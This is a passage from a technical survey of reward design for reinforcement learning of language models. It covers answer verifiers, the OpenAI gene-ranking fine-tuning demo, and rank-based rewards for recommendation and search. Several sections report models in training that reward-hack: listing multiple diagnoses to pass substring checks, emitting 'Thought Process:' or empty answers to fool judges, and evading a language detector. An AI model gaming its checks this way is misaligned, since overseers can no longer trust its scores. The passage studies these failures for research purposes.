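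Both scores would have dropped even if the model had lost no medical knowledge, because the judge's instructions were to penalize answers with several candidates, and a box with three diagnoses can't match the key exactly. One could measure that knowledge by scoring only the first diagnosis in each box.

Before training, the strict score was less than a fifth of the judged score. If the judge was mostly right, exact matching would have rejected more than 80% of the correct answers. A substring rule is appealing because it at least accepts longer phrases that contain the reference answer.

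The outcome also depended on the starting model. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 35.66% to 27.60% on the judged score after short-answer training. AlphaMed, which had already been trained on multiple choice, rose from 9.46% to 38.35%. One possible reason is that AlphaMed usually put a single answer in the box and rarely produced the lists that the reward would have reinforced. It also started much lower, so it had more room to improve.

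### Training a model to check answers

A judge can recognize "heart attack" and reject the list, but using a large one for every response is expensive. A smaller model trained only to compare answers with keys is cheaper. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, built such a verifier as follows:

1. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models on 24 sets of questions, including multiple-choice, mathematics and short-answer questions.
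2. They selected a part of these responses, and GPT-4o labeled each one twice as correct or incorrect. People checked the difficult mathematics and the disagreements in the training data, and all of the test data.
3. They added variations, such as Roman numerals for option letters, equivalent ways of writing a formula, and more than 1,000 ways of presenting a final answer.
4. They fine-tuned 14 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the resulting 43,204 examples.

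The table shows how often each verifier agreed with the human labels on short answers. The second test used questions from new sources and some responses from new models.

| Verifier | First test | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| LM Eval Harness (rules) | 44.51% | 45.09% |
| Math-Verify (rules, designed for mathematics) | 71.91% | 52.75% |
| CompassJudger, 7B (general judge) | 65.08% | 88.15% |
| GPT-4o (general judge) | 96.20% | 97.49% |
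| xVerify, 0.5B | 97.49% | 97.00% |
| xVerify, 3B | 97.23% | 97.63% |

So a model with half a billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o to check the first test's 6,122 responses of all types cost $13.09, or about $2,100 per million verdicts. A training run can need hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

However, these accuracies are weak evidence of how well xVerify handles medical synonyms. The labeling instructions required strict string matching for concise answers such as names, places and dates, and accepted equivalent meaning only for full sentences. The short-answer questions were also mostly general knowledge. xVerify may do well on them largely because it can find the final answer in a long response, which the rule-based graders often fail to do.

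Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, collected training data for their verifier during reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 questions, with four responses to each, and used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge that provided the reward. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the resulting 160,000 responses and verdicts. Because the responses came from a model in training, they included the odd layouts and unfinished answers that occur in practice. Su and colleagues excluded the 40,000 questions from all later experiments.

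The verifier can also give a graded reward based on its confidence. If its verdict is "correct", the reward is the probability it gave to that verdict. If its verdict is "incorrect", the reward is 1 minus that probability. A rejection with 60% confidence therefore gives a reward of 0.4, and one with 99% confidence gives 0.01.

### How much a better verifier helps

Su and colleagues then compared rewards by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with each one. They did this separately on 30,000 school mathematics questions and on 30,000 college exam questions from many subjects, which they had made short-answer by removing the options. The table gives accuracy in percent after training with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same question.

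| Reward | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| Substring match | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| 72B judge | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Trained 7B verifier | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| Trained 7B verifier, graded | 62.9 | 30.0 |

Jaccard similarity was nearly useless. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words in the answers lowered the reward for correct responses. Their mathematics answer keys averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, so a short correct answer would also score badly. Substring match did much better, perhaps because 60% of the mathematics questions and 45% of the others had answers that rules could check. The small verifier did about as well as the judge used to train it.

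The difference grew with more training data. From 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the many-subject test rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained verifier, but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with substring match. In mathematics, accuracy with substring match reached 63.1% at 60,000 questions and then dropped to 51.7%. Su and colleagues don't explain the decline. The model may have learned to include more candidate answers, as in the medical study, but they don't report checking for this.

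The judge that scored these tests, Qwen2.5-72B, had also provided the training rewards or taught the verifier that provided them. A model trained on those rewards could have learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepts, which would inflate the scores for model-based rewards. Su and colleagues found that the judge agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a kappa above 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge is therefore unlikely to be generally unreliable, but GPT-4o could make some of the same mistakes.

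In other experiments the gains were smaller. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it for the reward added only 0.8 points. This is probably because rules already work well for mathematics with short answers, leaving few errors for a better verifier to correct, whereas Su and colleagues' answer keys were much longer and more varied. *General-Reasoner* (2025) also used a trained verifier for questions from many fields, and its models were competitive with ones that had an additional supervised stage. That comparison involves new training data as well as a new verifier, so we can't tell how much the verifier contributed.

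An option that takes less compute is to apply a rule first and use a model to check only the answers the rule rejects, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* did in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, this added 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. Suppose a rule accepts half of the correct answers and no wrong ones, while a model accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the combination accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The rule must be strict, because the model doesn't check the answers it accepts. A substring match, for example, would accept the list of three diagnoses.

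### Which errors do lasting damage

When rules make errors, they mostly reject correct answers, while general-purpose models used as judges more often accept wrong ones. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for verifiers, warns that models trained as verifiers can also accept too many wrong answers.

A model in training can learn to exploit this tolerance. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge was easily fooled by phrases that typically open reasoning. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Five of ten runs with another judge collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers. They also report that in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a trained verifier that wrote out its reasoning was hacked, while one that only classified answers was not.

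The decimal-sum experiments of Egashira and colleagues help explain when this happens. Rewarding the word "Certainly" was less harmful than rewarding "python", which had ruined the model. The model rewarded for "Certainly" began its responses with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly. Its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

To explain the difference, they define the conditional advantage of a pattern as the average advantage, computed with a perfect verifier, of the responses that contain it. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than the others in their group. They then rewarded many different three-token phrases and found that the result depended mainly on the phrase's conditional advantage and how common it was at the start:

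| | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare at the start | The phrase spreads and accuracy levels off too low | The phrase usually dies out |

A box with several diagnoses is always wrong if the task is to give one answer, so its conditional advantage is negative. By this account, a substring reward is most dangerous for a model that already lists several answers fairly often. Developers can check how often a model does this by sampling responses before training. The comparison is loose, because the phrases earned a reward even when the answer was completely wrong, whereas a list earns one only if it includes the correct answer.

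In these experiments, accepting near misses on both sides of the true sum stalled learning. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the result was worse, probably because the reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A narrower tolerance is therefore not always safer. In *Med-U1*, the allowed range is part of the task, so answers within it aren't errors, but the reward doesn't encourage the model to be more precise than the range requires.

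Rejecting correct answers did less harm, even in an extreme case. One verifier rejected every response in English, which at first meant nearly all responses. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other fooled the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the arithmetic.

Short-answer models can sometimes adapt to a strict rule too. If "heart attack" never earns a reward, a model can learn to write "myocardial infarction", the term expected on a medical exam anyway. But if the key is a 40-word sentence whose wording is impossible to predict, nearly every response gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. False negatives can also do lasting harm. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training ended at 51.82% with the false negatives a rule naturally produced, and at 54.46% when another model had corrected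 them.

Researchers disagree about whether accepting wrong answers is always worse than rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison from *Rate or Fate?* that used random errors in coding tasks. Accuracy was 20.8% without errors, 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a coding model with verifiers of 4 and 30 billion parameters, and its best scores were 0.704 with the smaller verifier and 0.871 with the larger. The smaller verifier accepted most correct programs, but a larger share of the programs it accepted were wrong. Each verifier was used in only one run, and the paper cautions that the result doesn't prove false positives are inherently more harmful. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to the use of random errors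 in such studies, because a rule gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. This objection seems right for short answers, since a substring rule always accepts a list containing the key and the model can rely on that.

Occasional checks by a better verifier can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier in one step out of ten, the runs that had stalled reached nearly normal accuracy, but later. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning. Developers training models on short-answer tasks could use a strong judge in the same way, although it wouldn't be perfect.

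*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) avoids the matching problem by never checking the model's own answer. Its method, VeriFree, lets the model reason, then uses the probability that it would write the key next as the reward. Suppose the key is "myocardial infarction". After reasoning that points to a blocked heart artery, the model might give the key a probability of 0.6 and "heart attack" 0.3, for a reward of 0.6. Reasoning that points to a stroke might earn 0.02. A preference for the synonym still lowers the reward, but good reasoning no longer gets zero just because the model chose different words. VeriFree matched or beat training with a verifier on several tests, including MMLU-Pro, and needed less computing power. With a long key, however, the exact wording will be very unlikely even after good reasoning.

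## Ranking candidate genes: what accuracy-based and rank-based rewards ask for

A ranked list lets a model offer several answers openly instead of putting them all in an answer box meant for one. Lists of genes are fairly easy to check because genes have standard symbols, such as BRCA1, so a program can usually find the correct one by comparing strings. The designer still has to decide how much reward to give when the correct gene comes second or tenth.

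### OpenAI's demonstration

In December 2024, OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that let customers train its reasoning models using their own questions and scoring program, or grader. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, a commentary by one of the developers of Tülu 3, called RLVR "extremely similar" to reinforcement fine-tuning.

The demonstration video, OpenAI's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used about 1,100 case reports of rare genetic diseases, which Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab, and his collaborators had compiled from hundreds of scientific publications. Each report listed the patient's symptoms, as well as absent symptoms that help rule genes out. The model had to list the genes that might be responsible, most likely first, and explain its choice. In one case, the patient had seizures and two kinds of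 abnormal growth in the brain. The trained model identified the disorder that this combination suggests and correctly ranked TSC2 first.

The grader gave a score of 1 if the correct gene was first in the list, and the score fell gradually to zero as the gene's position dropped. In an example on a slide that The Decoder reproduced, the correct gene, FOXE3, was second, so the answer scored 0.7.

On about 200 cases, o1-mini put the correct gene first 17.7% of the time before training and 31% afterwards. The larger model o1 scored 25%. The presenters showed how often the correct gene was among the first five only on a chart, without giving the figures. According to The Decoder, the trained model's lists included the correct gene at any position in up to 45% of cases, so reordering alone could not have put it first in more than about 45%.

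With 200 cases, the improvement from 17.7% to 31% is much too large to be chance. The 6-point lead over o1 is less certain, at only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. OpenAI trained with just one grader in the demonstration, so we can't tell whether partial credit for lower positions helped.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment, because o1-mini shut down in October 2025. By then, OpenAI had opened reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organizations, with o4-mini as the model to train (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*). In mid-2026, OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* still listed o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. Some existing customers can start fine-tuning jobs until January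 6, 2027, but reinforcement fine-tuning has probably had no model to run on since October 2026.

### Which order earns the most

Three simple rewards for a ranked list are:

- **Hit reward:** 1 if the correct gene is anywhere in the list, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reciprocal-rank reward:** 1/r, where r is the position of the correct gene, and 0 if the gene is missing.
- **First-place reward:** 1 if the correct gene is first, and 0 otherwise.

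The hit reward is accuracy-based because it depends only on whether the list contains the answer. The reciprocal-rank reward and OpenAI's grader are both rank-based, but OpenAI's grader gave second place 0.7, while reciprocal rank gives it 0.5. Customers of OpenAI's service could use any of these rewards because OpenAI accepted graders written as Python scripts.

The calculations from here until the discussion of the Llama experiment follow from these definitions and GRPO's formula. They don't come from OpenAI or any other source. Suppose the evidence in a case gives gene A a 50% chance of being responsible, gene B 30% and gene C 20%. The table shows the average reward for different lists.

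| List | Hit | First place | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.717 |
| A, C, B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.700 |
| B, A, C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.617 |
| C, B, A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.517 |
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.650 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

For the list A, B, C, the average reciprocal-rank reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.717. The reverse order gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.517. The hit reward is 1.0 for any order of the three genes, so putting the likeliest gene first does not increase it. The first-place reward depends only on which gene is first.

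To see why sorting by probability always maximizes the reciprocal-rank reward, take two neighboring genes at positions i and i + 1. The upper one has probability p and the lower one has a higher probability, q. Swapping them changes the average reward by:

(q − p) × (1/i − 1/(i + 1))

Both factors are positive, so the swap always raises the expected reward. For example, swapping the first two genes in the list B, A, C adds 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1. Any unsorted list has at least one such pair, so swaps can keep improving it until the probabilities run from highest to lowest. The same argument works for any reward that falls with every position. The same order is therefore best under OpenAI's grader, at least down to the position where its score reaches zero.

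These rewards weight positions differently. Moving the correct gene from second place to first adds 0.5 to the reciprocal-rank reward, while moving it from fifth to fourth adds 0.05. This weighting may not match how people use the list. If a laboratory tests the candidates one at a time, either move saves one test. If it tests the top five together, the order within the five doesn't matter, and a hit reward based only on the first five positions would fit better.

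A sorted list also doesn't show how confident the model is. A model that gives gene A a 90% chance produces the same list as one that gives it 50%, unless the answer has to include probabilities.

### Why a longer list never loses

Adding a gene to the end of a list does not change the positions of the others. If the new gene has probability p of being correct and lands at position n, it adds p to the average hit reward and p/n to the average reciprocal-rank reward. A wrong gene at the end does not lower either reward, so the model has no incentive to stop adding genes unless the designer adds a length penalty or limits the number of items.

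This problem is easiest to see with the hit reward. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and a list of all of them would get full marks on every question. Under the reciprocal-rank reward, that list would score well only if the likely genes came first, but cutting it to the first ten would still never raise the score. In practice, responses have a token limit, and the extractor might be unable to read a list that reaches it.

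The reciprocal-rank reward reduces the incentive to add unlikely genes. A tenth gene with a 1% chance of being correct adds 0.01 to the average hit reward but only 0.001 to the average reciprocal-rank reward. Putting an unlikely gene at the top also pushes all the others down, which lowers the reciprocal-rank reward but doesn't affect the hit reward.

### How GRPO changes the incentives

Under GRPO, a reward is only useful if it differs within a group. Suppose a model writes four lists for the same case, with the correct gene at positions 1, 2, 3 and 5. All four earn 1 under the hit reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about order. The reciprocal-rank rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.2. The table shows the resulting advantages and those for a second group, in which no list has the correct gene first and one omits it.

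| Position of the correct gene | Hit | First place | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.62, −0.03, −0.58, −1.02 |
| 2, 3, 5, missing | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.32, +0.41, −0.32, −1.41 |

In the first group, the first-place and reciprocal-rank rewards have similar effects. Both strongly reinforce the list with the correct gene at the top, and the list with the gene in second place gets almost no credit even from the reciprocal-rank reward. The rewards differ more in the second group, where the first-place reward gives no signal but the reciprocal-rank reward still favors the better lists. A rank-based reward should therefore help most on cases where the model includes the correct gene in its lists but rarely puts it first.

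As with half credit for multiple-choice answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone partial success the same advantage as a full one. If seven of eight lists miss the correct gene and the eighth is a very long list with the gene in 20th place, that list's reward is only 0.05, but its advantage is the same as if the gene were first. On hard questions, the reciprocal-rank reward can therefore encourage long lists as strongly as the hit reward does, even though the extra items add little to the average score. Dropping the division would avoid this but would give those questions very little weight.

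OpenAI's guide similarly recommends testing the model before training and says a score between the minimum and the maximum leaves enough to learn from. This check isn't quite sufficient for an algorithm like GRPO. A model that always earns 1 on half the questions and always 0 on the other half averages 0.5 but has nothing to learn from. Developers would do better to check how much scores vary between responses to the same question.

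### A re-creation with Llama models

*Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models*, a blog post from March 2025, compared the reciprocal-rank reward with the first-place reward, which it calls "binary". The task was related to OpenAI's but easier to set up, and used genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease to find regions of the genome that differ. These regions often contain several genes, and the model had to rank them by how likely they were to contribute to the disease. OpenAI's model had to propose candidate genes from a patient's symptoms, whereas the Llama model received a list of candidates that always included the correct one.

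The experiment used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 600 examples and tested it on about 270 others, with no correct gene appearing in both sets. To save memory, only a small set of added weights was updated. Training took about 12 hours on one processor and cost about $50. With the reciprocal-rank reward, the share of cases in which the model ranked the correct gene first rose from 24% to 50%. Llama 3.1 70B, about nine times larger, scored 48% without this training.

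More than half of that gain may come from finishing the answer within the token limit rather than from knowing more about genetics. In 36% of cases, the untrained model reasoned for so long that it had no tokens left for the list. Telling it to reason in 200 words or less nearly eliminated this problem and raised its score to 38%. The same instruction made no difference to the model trained with the reciprocal-rank reward, so the fairer comparison is 38% against 50%. With 270 test cases, a 12-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

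During training, the average reward rose from about 0.35 to nearly 0.8. The post describes this as the average rank improving from 3 to 1.25, but the reciprocal of the average of 1/r is not generally the average rank. If the correct gene is first in 75% of lists and fifth in the other 25%, the average reward is 0.8 and the average rank is 2.

The two rewards led to almost the same top-1 accuracy, 50% with reciprocal rank and 48% with first place. The reciprocal-rank model did better when lower positions counted too, and its lead was statistically significant from the top five onward. This is expected, since the first-place reward depends only on the first gene. However, the post describes only one training run with each reward, and a significance test on the test cases doesn't account for differences between runs.

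The shorter reasoning prompt also affected the two models differently. It lowered the first-place model's score from 48% to 38%, the same as the untrained model's score with that prompt. The post doesn't explain why. The first-place model may have come to depend on longer reasoning, but one run isn't enough to tell whether the reward was responsible.

Smaller models needed extra rewards to follow the layout. One of these penalized any unnecessary text in the list of genes, and Llama 3.2 3B soon learned to avoid the penalty by naming a single gene instead of ranking several. The reciprocal-rank reward favors longer lists, but only weakly. In the example with genes A, B and C, naming A alone lowers the average reward from 0.717 to 0.5, so the total reward still rises if this avoids more than 0.217 in penalties.

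The post did not test the hit reward, which would have been useless for this task. The correct gene was always among the candidates in the prompt, so a model could earn the full reward by copying all of them in any order. Comparing hit and rank-based rewards requires a task in which the model has to think of the candidates itself, such as diagnosing a patient without a list of options.

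## Recommendation and document search: rewards for a whole ranking

A patient usually has one correct diagnosis, but someone who asks for movie suggestions may like several of them. When a list can contain more than one correct item, the reward can depend on the position of each. Recommendation and document search have standard scores for this, which researchers now also use as rewards for language models.

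### Scoring every relevant item

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives credit for every relevant item in a list, and less credit the lower the item stands:

DCG = sum over all positions k of rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Here rel(k) is 1 if the item at position k is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A relevant item adds 1 to the DCG at position 1, 0.63 at position 2, 0.5 at position 3 and 0.29 at position 10. A list of three items with relevant ones at positions 1 and 3 therefore has a DCG of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

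Normalized DCG (NDCG) divides the list's DCG by the DCG of the best possible list. If only those two items are relevant, the best list puts them first and second and has a DCG of 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. If the list also missed a third relevant item, the best possible DCG is 2.13 and the NDCG is 0.70. The reciprocal-rank reward is 1 in both cases because it depends only on the position of the first relevant item.

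With a single relevant item at position r, NDCG is 1 / log₂(r + 1). It falls more slowly than the reciprocal rank, which is 0.5 in second place and 0.1 in tenth. Under GRPO, DCG and NDCG are interchangeable as rewards, because all the lists in a group are for the same request and dividing their scores by the same number doesn't change the advantages. All NDCG results below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

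### Credit for a bad item in a good list

In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) trained models to recommend movies. The model reads a Reddit conversation and writes 20 titles with their release years. A movie counts as relevant if it received positive feedback in the real conversation. Repeated titles and titles outside a fixed catalog earn nothing.

The simplest approach is to use the DCG of the whole list as the GRPO reward, but then every word in the list shares the same advantage. Training reinforces a poor movie in 20th place because of good movies at the top, even though the model had already written those, and it discourages a good movie when the rest of the list is poor.

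Rank-GRPO instead gives each position its own return. In the logarithmic version, this is the DCG from that position onward. For the list with relevant items in places 1 and 3, the returns are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The second movie still gets 0.5 because the one after it is relevant. This makes some sense, since each title can influence the titles that follow. But Zhu and colleagues expected the user's request to matter more than the earlier titles, so they also tried a version with steeper decay:

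return at position k = sum over positions j from k onward of rel(j) / Γ^(j − k)

With Γ (gamma) set to 2, the returns in the example are 1.25, 0.5 and 1. Zhu and colleagues used an infinite Γ, which leaves only each item's own relevance, so the returns are 1, 0 and 1.

The advantage then compares each return with the returns at the same position in the other lists. Suppose a model writes four lists of three movies. List A has relevant movies in places 1 and 3, and lists B, C and D each have one, in places 2, 1 and 3. The formulas give these advantages:

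| | GRPO with DCG | Rank-GRPO, logarithmic | Rank-GRPO, steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A, place 1 (relevant) | +1.53 | +1.53 | +1.00 |
| List A, place 2 (irrelevant) | +1.53 | +0.38 | −0.58 |
| List A, place 3 (relevant) | +1.53 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| List B, place 2 (relevant) | −0.71 | +0.92 | +1.73 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces list A's irrelevant movie and discourages list B's relevant one. The logarithmic version corrects the error in list B but only reduces the one in list A, while the steep version corrects both.

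The steep version gives no extra credit for naming a relevant movie early. Even so, the model does best at each position to write the most likely movie it hasn't yet listed, and doing this from the top down produces a list sorted by probability. This fits the training curves, in which relevance at positions 15 and 20 rose and then fell while relevance near the top kept rising, as if relevant movies entered low on the list and later moved up.

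Comparing positions across lists has a weakness because the lists may start with different movies. Ideally, the comparison would use only lists that start with the same ones, but this would take far too many samples. If only one movie is relevant, a list that names it second can earn a reward in second place, but a list that names it first can't. Both versions of Rank-GRPO then discourage the second movie in the better list.

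DCG over 20 places also gives the model no reason to stop at 20, so Rank-GRPO gives each extra item a reward of −0.1. If the list is too short, the missing places get zero and the marker that ends it gets −0.1. In a test with the smallest model, removing these penalties made results noticeably worse, but values between −0.01 and −1 all worked about equally well.

### How much credit by position helped

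The main dataset had 383,013 training conversations and 10,972 test conversations. Before reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models the catalog and the layout. They made the examples by mapping GPT-4o's recommendations to the catalog and reordering them. Without this stage, the smallest model finished with an NDCG of 4.31 instead of 10.79. The table gives the NDCG of the 20 recommendations.

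| | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.21 | 1.76 | 5.80 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.04 | 8.19 | 8.42 |
| Then GRPO | 9.45 | 10.97 | 11.70 |
| Or Rank-GRPO, logarithmic | 10.17 | 11.34 | 12.39 |
| Or Rank-GRPO, steep | 10.79 | 11.53 | 12.83 |

The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than both GPT-4o without extra training (11.97) and a system that called GPT-4o five to seven times per request (12.27).

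The steep version beat ordinary GRPO by 0.6 to 1.3 points and the logarithmic version by 0.2 to 0.6. Most standard errors were between 0.10 and 0.25 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Still, the order was the same for all three models, and also on ReDial, a smaller set of movie conversations, where the steep version beat GRPO by 2.1 to 3.2 points for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues tuned the training settings for GRPO and reused them for Rank-GRPO, which if anything favors GRPO. But they describe the length penalties only as part of Rank-GRPO, so the penalties may explain some of its lead.

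Ordinary GRPO still achieved between 64% and 83% of the steep version's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. With enough lists, a bad movie will appear in poor lists as well as good ones, so much of the misplaced credit should average out.

If misplaced credit is worst at the end of a list, fixing it should help most there. Zhu and colleagues report larger gains toward the end, but the test results are mixed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the steep version raised recall (the share of relevant movies that the list includes) by 14% in the first five places and by 8% over all 20. For the smallest model, both figures were about 13%.

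The effect on titles outside the catalog is clearer. Models trained with either method gradually produced more of these titles during reinforcement learning, but the increase was slower with Rank-GRPO. Its steep version gives such a title a reward of zero at its own position, whereas ordinary GRPO reinforces the title whenever the rest of the list is good enough.

### Exact match, NDCG and a mixture

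Rank-GRPO changes how credit is divided within a list, but every method in its comparison uses a rank-based reward. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares rank-based and accuracy-based rewards directly. Its model, Evo-Rec, has 1.7 billion parameters and predicts the next product in a customer's history, with only one product counted as correct.

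The model first writes its reasoning. A procedure called beam search then looks for the ten products to which the model gives the highest probability after that reasoning, and ranks them. It can return only products from the catalog. Training samples 16 pieces of reasoning for each customer and rewards each one according to the ranking that follows it. The four rewards were:

- **Exact match:** full reward for the correct product. The formula requires first place, but the description of the experiment accepts any of the ten places.
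- **Prefix match:** partial reward for a product whose code begins like the correct one. Each product has a three-part code, and similar products share the first parts.
- **NDCG:** 1 / log₂(r + 1) if the correct product is in the top ten, and 0 otherwise.
- **Hybrid:** the average of the NDCG reward and a hit reward for the top ten.

Training with the NDCG reward gave the best result on video games, an NDCG of 7.46. The other three rewards gave 6.99, 5.61 and 5.38, compared with 2.25 before reinforcement learning. With 6,142 test cases, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the 0.47-point lead over the second-best reward could be chance. The leads of 1.85 and 2.08 points over the other two are too large to be explained by chance. Video games were the only one of the three product categories covered by this experiment.

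Training with the NDCG reward also put the correct product in the top ten most often, in 11.49% of cases against 10.73%, 9.58% and 9.12%. A rank-based reward may therefore work better even for a developer who cares only about hits. One likely reason is that a rank-based reward still gives a training signal when every ranking in a group contains the correct product.

Zhu and colleagues think the hybrid did worse because it puts too much weight on finding the product and too little on its position. GRPO's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose four rankings put the correct product first, fifth, tenth and nowhere:

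| Position | Hit | Hybrid | NDCG | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.58 | +1.14 | +1.59 | +1.70 |
| 5 | +0.58 | +0.30 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| 10 | +0.58 | +0.16 | −0.36 | −0.57 |
| Missing | −1.73 | −1.61 | −1.15 | −0.82 |

The hybrid reinforces the reasoning that led to tenth place, while NDCG discourages it. But if all four rankings included the product, the two would give identical advantages, because the hybrid would only halve the differences between rewards and add a constant.

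In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the ranked ten with ten random draws from the model's probabilities. The draws have no order, so the reward could depend only on whether they included the correct product, and NDCG fell to 5.70. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because random draws also included the correct product less often and left most groups with no reward.

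### Penalizing confident mistakes

Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniOneRec*, added a rank-based part to an accuracy-based reward. Here each response is a single product, and beam search supplies a group of 16 different ones. The correct product earns 1. The wrong products share a total penalty of 1, with larger shares for those the model considered more likely:

penalty for a wrong product at rank ρ = [1 / log(ρ + 1)] / [sum of the same quantity over all wrong products]

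If the correct product is the model's third choice in a group of four, the rewards are −0.49, −0.31, +1 and −0.21, and the advantages are −0.83, −0.52, +1.71 and −0.36. With the accuracy-based reward alone, the correct product would get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The penalty therefore hardly changes the correct product's advantage, but it shifts more of the negative advantage to the wrong products ranked above it.

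The penalty has a questionable effect when all four products are wrong. An accuracy-based reward would then give no signal. With the penalty, the formula gives the products advantages of −1.64, +0.04, +0.64 and +0.95, so training reinforces the least likely wrong product most. This makes the model less confident in its mistake but gives it no information about the right answer.

Kong and colleagues found that the combined reward worked better than accuracy alone, but showed this only in a chart. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the reward in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* and tested it with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on two categories of Amazon products. They also tried rewarding similarity in meaning to the correct product, and using a conventional recommender's scores as the reward. The table gives the NDCG and the percentage of cases in which the correct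 product was in the top ten.

| Reward | Industrial, hits | Industrial, NDCG | Toys, hits | Toys, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 17.05 | 12.20 | 10.86 | 7.33 |
| Accuracy and rank penalty | 17.07 | 12.56 | 11.25 | 7.62 |
| Similarity in meaning | 5.87 | 3.94 | 5.56 | 3.07 |
| Conventional recommender | 8.89 | 4.14 | 4.37 | 1.97 |

The rank penalty added 0.36 and 0.29 points of NDCG. On industrial products, the hit rate barely changed, so the gain came from better ordering. Both gains are less than twice the standard error, which is about 0.4 points for industrial products and 0.2 for toys. They support rank-based rewards, but much more weakly than the Evo-Rec comparison does.

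The last two rewards failed because of reward hacking. Both kept rising during training while the recommendations got worse. Kong and colleagues saw the same thing when they used a conventional recommender's scores as the reward. A product can resemble the correct one, or get a high score from another recommender, without being what the customer chose next.

### Scoring documents one at a time

In document search, a fast search engine often finds candidates and a slower model ranks them. *ERANK* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for the second step. The model scores each document from 0 to 10 without seeing the others, and sorting the scores produces the ranking. Its reward can still depend on the other documents.

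Each of the 2,048 training queries came with 20 documents, usually one of them relevant. The model scored every document five times, and a program sorted all 100 scores together. Cai and colleagues' reciprocal-rank reward then worked as follows:

- A relevant document earns 1/r, where r is its position among the 100.
- An irrelevant document that ranks above any scoring of a relevant one gets a penalty of 1 divided by the best position of a relevant document.
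- An irrelevant document below all the relevant ones earns 1 − (score − reference)² / 100. The reference is the score from the model before reinforcement learning, which keeps the scores from drifting.
- A response without a readable score gets −1.

The NDCG version replaces 1/r with DCG's discount and makes the same change to the penalty. A third reward, which Cai and colleagues call pointwise, does not depend on the ranking. Each document earns 1 − (score − reference)² / 100, where the reference is a larger model's score for that document. If the larger model gave a document 9, a score of 7 earns 0.96.

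The table gives results on four groups of tests. FollowIR measures how well a ranking adapts to instructions, and the other columns give NDCG for the top ten items.

| Reward | Average | BRIGHT | FollowIR | BEIR (five sets) | TREC DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 22.0 | 11.2 | 30.0 | 68.1 |
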